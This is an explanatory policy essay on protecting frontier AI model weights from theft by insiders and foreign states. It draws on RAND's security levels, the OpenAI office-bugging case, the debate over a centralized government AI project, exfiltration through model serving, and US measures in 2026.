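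Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, and Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment of October 27 doesn't include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage. Prosecutors said in November that they weren't aware of any evidence that he had committed either or had acted for a foreign government, though one of them told the court that his computer had trade-secret material on it.

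On November 24 a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyer, David Rizk, said he thought most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

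Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, puts a Saudi engineer's secret recordings of OpenAI meetings at more than 160 hours. At 16 kb/s, which is enough for clear speech, 160 hours of audio takes up 1.15 GB. People speak about 150 words a minute, so a full transcript would have about 1.4 million words and take up less than 9 MB. Kimi K3's weights are about 180,000 times larger than the transcript. Even under RAND's strictest cap, 400 KB an hour, the transcript could be sent out in less than a day, and a recorder with its own memory card or wireless connection doesn't have to use the company's network.

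OpenAI found the recorder in a routine check about two days after somebody plugged it in. That is much faster than the monthly sweep RAND gives as an example for SL3. But if the prosecutors are right about the files on Alfozan's computer, he had been recording meetings for weeks by then.

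## Would file size make a government-run AI project easier to keep secret?

Some people think the U.S. government should protect advanced AI as it tried to protect the atomic bomb, by concentrating the work in one guarded project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The commission mainly wanted the U.S. to build AGI before China did, but such a project would also have to keep China from getting its weights.

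### The case for one project

A single project could keep very few copies of the weights, store them on machines with no internet connection, and let only vetted people near them. Today, several American companies each have their own storage, cloud partners and hiring rules, and a thief can target the one with the weakest security.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts in its rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably access to the government's best protection. A participant in an online debate on the question added that engineers would have to check only one set of software for flaws instead of three slightly different ones.

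AI Frontiers expects a government-run AI project to start from the sealed facilities that U.S. agencies use for highly classified work. These have thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers with no outside connection, and staff can't bring phones or fitness trackers into some areas. The project would probably also have to investigate where its hardware came from. It would still need to limit what people inside the building can read and carry out.

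The best technical argument for government involvement comes from RAND, which concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Its SL5 benchmark includes eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, and protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most restricted Top Secret information. RAND left out measures that need new scientific research, but some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and some of the work may take years.

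A government can help keep an AI project secret without owning it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) proposed that private laboratories keep building the models. For the riskiest ones, the government would audit the data centers, require security clearances for staff, and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold has written extensively about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, but he compares these laboratories to private nuclear facilities and thinks public disclosure can't protect them from spies.

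Experts disagree about whether even SL5 would be enough, and there is no working SL5 system to test. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that past breaches clearly show standard industry practice is not enough. He also thought the pessimists went slightly too far, because states are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it.

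### What clearances didn't prevent

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. According to AI Frontiers, it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, staff lived on site and couldn't discuss their work with their families. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, nevertheless gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy.

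Vetting has to be almost perfect for a project as large as the Manhattan Project. Even if each of its 129,000 employees had a 99.999% chance of being trustworthy, there would be a 72% chance that at least one wasn't. Dividing up the knowledge mattered so much because it meant that most employees knew very little about the bomb.

Manning, Snowden, Martin and Teixeira all had clearances too, as did Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. According to the FBI, Montes memorized documents at work and typed them up in the evening, rather than taking them home.

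A spy who memorized secrets, as Montes did, could not steal Kimi K3's weights, because nobody can memorize 1.56 TB. Most government secrets lack this protection, which doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty. The weights are more like a bomb's plutonium than its design, since they are expensive to make and hard to take out unaided. But copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with plutonium.

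Large files make only the weights harder to steal. Someone in Fuchs's position could still describe how the project trained its model. An employee who wanted to expose the project, as Snowden exposed the NSA's surveillance, would not need the weights, only a memo on what the model can do and how the government plans to use it.

A government project might also be a good place to recruit insiders. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that intelligence officers often give a target a story that fits his beliefs. Someone who thinks AI should be available to everyone may believe he is helping to share it, and someone who thinks progress is too fast may believe a leak will slow it down. If the employees disagree about how the government uses the model, a recruiter has more such stories to choose from.

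### How many people need the weights?

RAND's experts were split over limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people. A government project could try better vetting instead. If each person has a 99.9% chance of being trustworthy, cutting a group from 300 to 30 lowers the chance that it includes a thief from 26% to 3%. Vetting that raised each person's chance of being trustworthy to 99.99% would achieve the same reduction without shrinking the group. But a smaller group is easier to verify, because a project can count the people on its access list but can only guess whether its vetting has made them ten times less likely to steal.

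Opponents of cutting access worry about the people who would lose it. Nevo replies that "most of the work done in the labs" doesn't require direct read access to the frontier model's full weights. Most researchers could work through restricted interfaces instead.

One of RAND's examples is an interface for fine-tuning a finished model. A researcher sends in numbers that represent a piece of text and gets back the results from the model's last layer. She then sends in a measure of how those results should change, and the interface calculates how the input should change to produce that effect. This lets her train additions at either end of the model without reading the weights in between.

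This wouldn't suit everyone, because, as RAND acknowledges, many existing workflows give users the full weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). Safety researchers may therefore be among the people most affected by the strictest rules. They could work in a sealed room, which RAND suggests for work that needs the most flexibility but expects to cost more and be harder to scale.

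Nevo also suggested arranging access so that no single person, or even a small group, could take the complete weights. A large file makes this easier. If ten administrators each control a tenth of Kimi K3's weights, a dishonest one can take only 156 GB, which is of limited use alone. The scheme fails if one of them can also read a complete backup.

If Nevo is right, strict rules for a few dozen people could protect the weights, and most researchers could work fairly normally. But under Arnold's proposal, the methods for building the riskiest models would also be secret, and far more people know those. To protect its know-how as well as its weights, a project would have to get security clearances for most of its researchers, however large the weight file was.

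### A richer target, with fewer people to choose from

Forethought's main security objection to a single project is that it would attract more serious attacks. China would probably find the project's weights harder to steal but would also have more reason to try. The attacks might also start earlier, before the project had finished building its defenses.

More theft attempts can outweigh better protection. An attacker who has a 10% chance of success per attempt and tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If a central project halves his chance per attempt to 5% but he tries 30 times, his overall chance rises to 79%. These numbers are invented, and Forethought doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. It thinks centralizing is more likely to keep the weights from weaker groups than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

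A central project that hired enough people and put up enough buildings could also have more weak points than the companies it replaced. In the online debate, a supporter of centralizing argued that several projects would mean more people who could talk or spy. A critic replied that a national effort to beat China would involve so much money and hiring that the number of such people might not fall. The critic also expected the U.S. government to be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, for two to five projects. Forethought likewise suggests that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

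Vetting would also restrict whom the project could hire. Standard government background checks can take months or years, and AI Frontiers doubts that a large share of the researchers the project would want could pass them. By one measure it cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. That measure counts people by where they earned their first degree and seems to be worldwide, so it includes many who work in China and would never apply. The share among people an American project could recruit is presumably lower, though still large enough to matter.

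Others might refuse. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if somebody told them to live in rural North Dakota. Unlike today's top engineers, the scientists at Los Alamos didn't have offers from several rich technology companies. This objection is much weaker if the strictest rules bind only a few people, because most employees could then live where they like.

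Secrecy can also slow the work down. Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic and worries that fewer projects would mean less innovation, although pooling the available processors would speed the work up. If restrictions made a two-year project take 30% longer, the delay would be about seven months, which is the average lead of American models over Chinese ones on Epoch AI's index. Security measures could therefore set a project back by as much time as a theft would.

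Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of how much power one project would hold. It considers the effect on theft unclear.

### What happens when people use the model

RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", meaning running the model for users. That is a large exception, since models are usually built for this purpose. To answer a question, a machine has to hold some or all of the weights and send back a response, which gives a thief who controls the machine a channel for sending out the weights.

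Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is currently no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. He contrasted this with encryption, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it.

RAND recommends developing a device for AI modeled on the hardware security module, a sealed device that performs operations with a secret key but never releases it. In this case file size makes the defender's job harder. A typical key is 256 bits long and fits on a tiny chip, but a sealed device for Kimi K3 would have to hold 1.56 TB of weights and the powerful processors that use them.

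The more people a project serves, the more isolation it gives up. The table compares three cases for a model the size of Kimi K3. In the first, a sealed project, 500 researchers work inside and each take out 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) of notes and results per working day. In the second, 100,000 government employees each receive that much from the model. The third uses OpenAI's output in early 2024. The figures for the first two cases are assumptions.

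| Project | Tokens leaving per year | Data at 2 bytes per token | Data at 1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed research project | 1.25 billion | 2.5 GB (0.2% of the weights) | 0.16 GB (0.01%) |
| Service for 100,000 officials | 250 billion | 500 GB (32%) | 31 GB (2%) |
| Public chatbot | 49 trillion | 97 TB (62 times the weights) | 6.1 TB (3.9 times) |

RAND's example cap for SL4, 5% of the weights per year, would allow 78 GB a year. The sealed project stays far below that even without compression. The service for officials fits only if it compresses its answers. With a million users, it would send out 313 GB a year even at 1 bit per token, which is four times the allowance. Software agents that work all day would each use far more than 10,000 tokens. The public chatbot would far exceed the cap.

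A service for agencies can keep its answers on a classified network, an advantage that the table leaves out. A thief who got the weights off the protected machines would still have to get them out of that network. The government's poor record with removable media is a reason not to rely too heavily on this barrier.

Serving more agencies also tends to require more copies of the weights. The government keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and a model generally has to run on each network where people use it. If five networks had ten administrators each, 50 people would have access to the weights, more than the low tens some of RAND's experts wanted. Forethought suggests that a central project could limit its own power by letting many companies fine-tune its models and sell access to them. If each company needed its own copy, the project would lose much of the security it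 gained by centralizing. An interface like RAND's could let companies fine-tune the models without holding copies, but only for the kinds of training it supports.

A sealed project can therefore benefit from the size of its weights, but few people can use its model. The model might still be worth having if it mainly does research and the project releases only the results.

### American measures in 2026

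The White House issued two directives on advanced AI in June 2026 and announced an agreement with companies in September. None of the public versions is known to set a specific rule for storing weights or limiting outbound traffic.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk but doesn't define them. It also rules out using this framework to create a mandatory license for new models.

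The order doesn't specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or use of the model through the developer's own interface. The difference greatly affects the risk of theft, because a copy on a government network would put the weights on more machines, under more administrators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The framework that officials completed over the summer may define "access", but three people familiar with the discussions said the White House didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

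The second directive, which Trump signed on June 5, covers military and intelligence use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to partner with "willing" companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The help may include vetting staff, sharing intelligence on threats, testing defenses and securing data centers. This is close to what RAND thought SL5 would need, but companies can decline it. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as preventing others from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models.

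The same memorandum calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff without delay, and for model exchanges accessible from several separate secure networks. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) interprets the memorandum as a tacit admission that classification and slow purchasing have left the military behind commercial users. Trump also directed agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or substantially change a model the military depends on. The simplest way to do that may be for the government to hold its own copy.

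Several parts of the memorandum could still lead to rules on weights. Officials had until September 3 to plan high-security computing facilities and until October 3 to draw up baseline security practices for AI in national security agencies. A classified annex, also due by September 3, could contain limits on outbound traffic that the public wouldn't know about.

Export controls could restrict some transfers of weights abroad, but they wouldn't specify how a company should guard its servers. An earlier rule covered certain model weights, but the government rescinded it in 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected a replacement.

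On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover what models can do, including the risk that they hack into other systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither the Hindustan Times report nor Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* mentions theft of the weights.

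California comes closer to a rule on weights with a law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't specify the measures, so developers can choose whether to cap outbound traffic and how low to set the cap.
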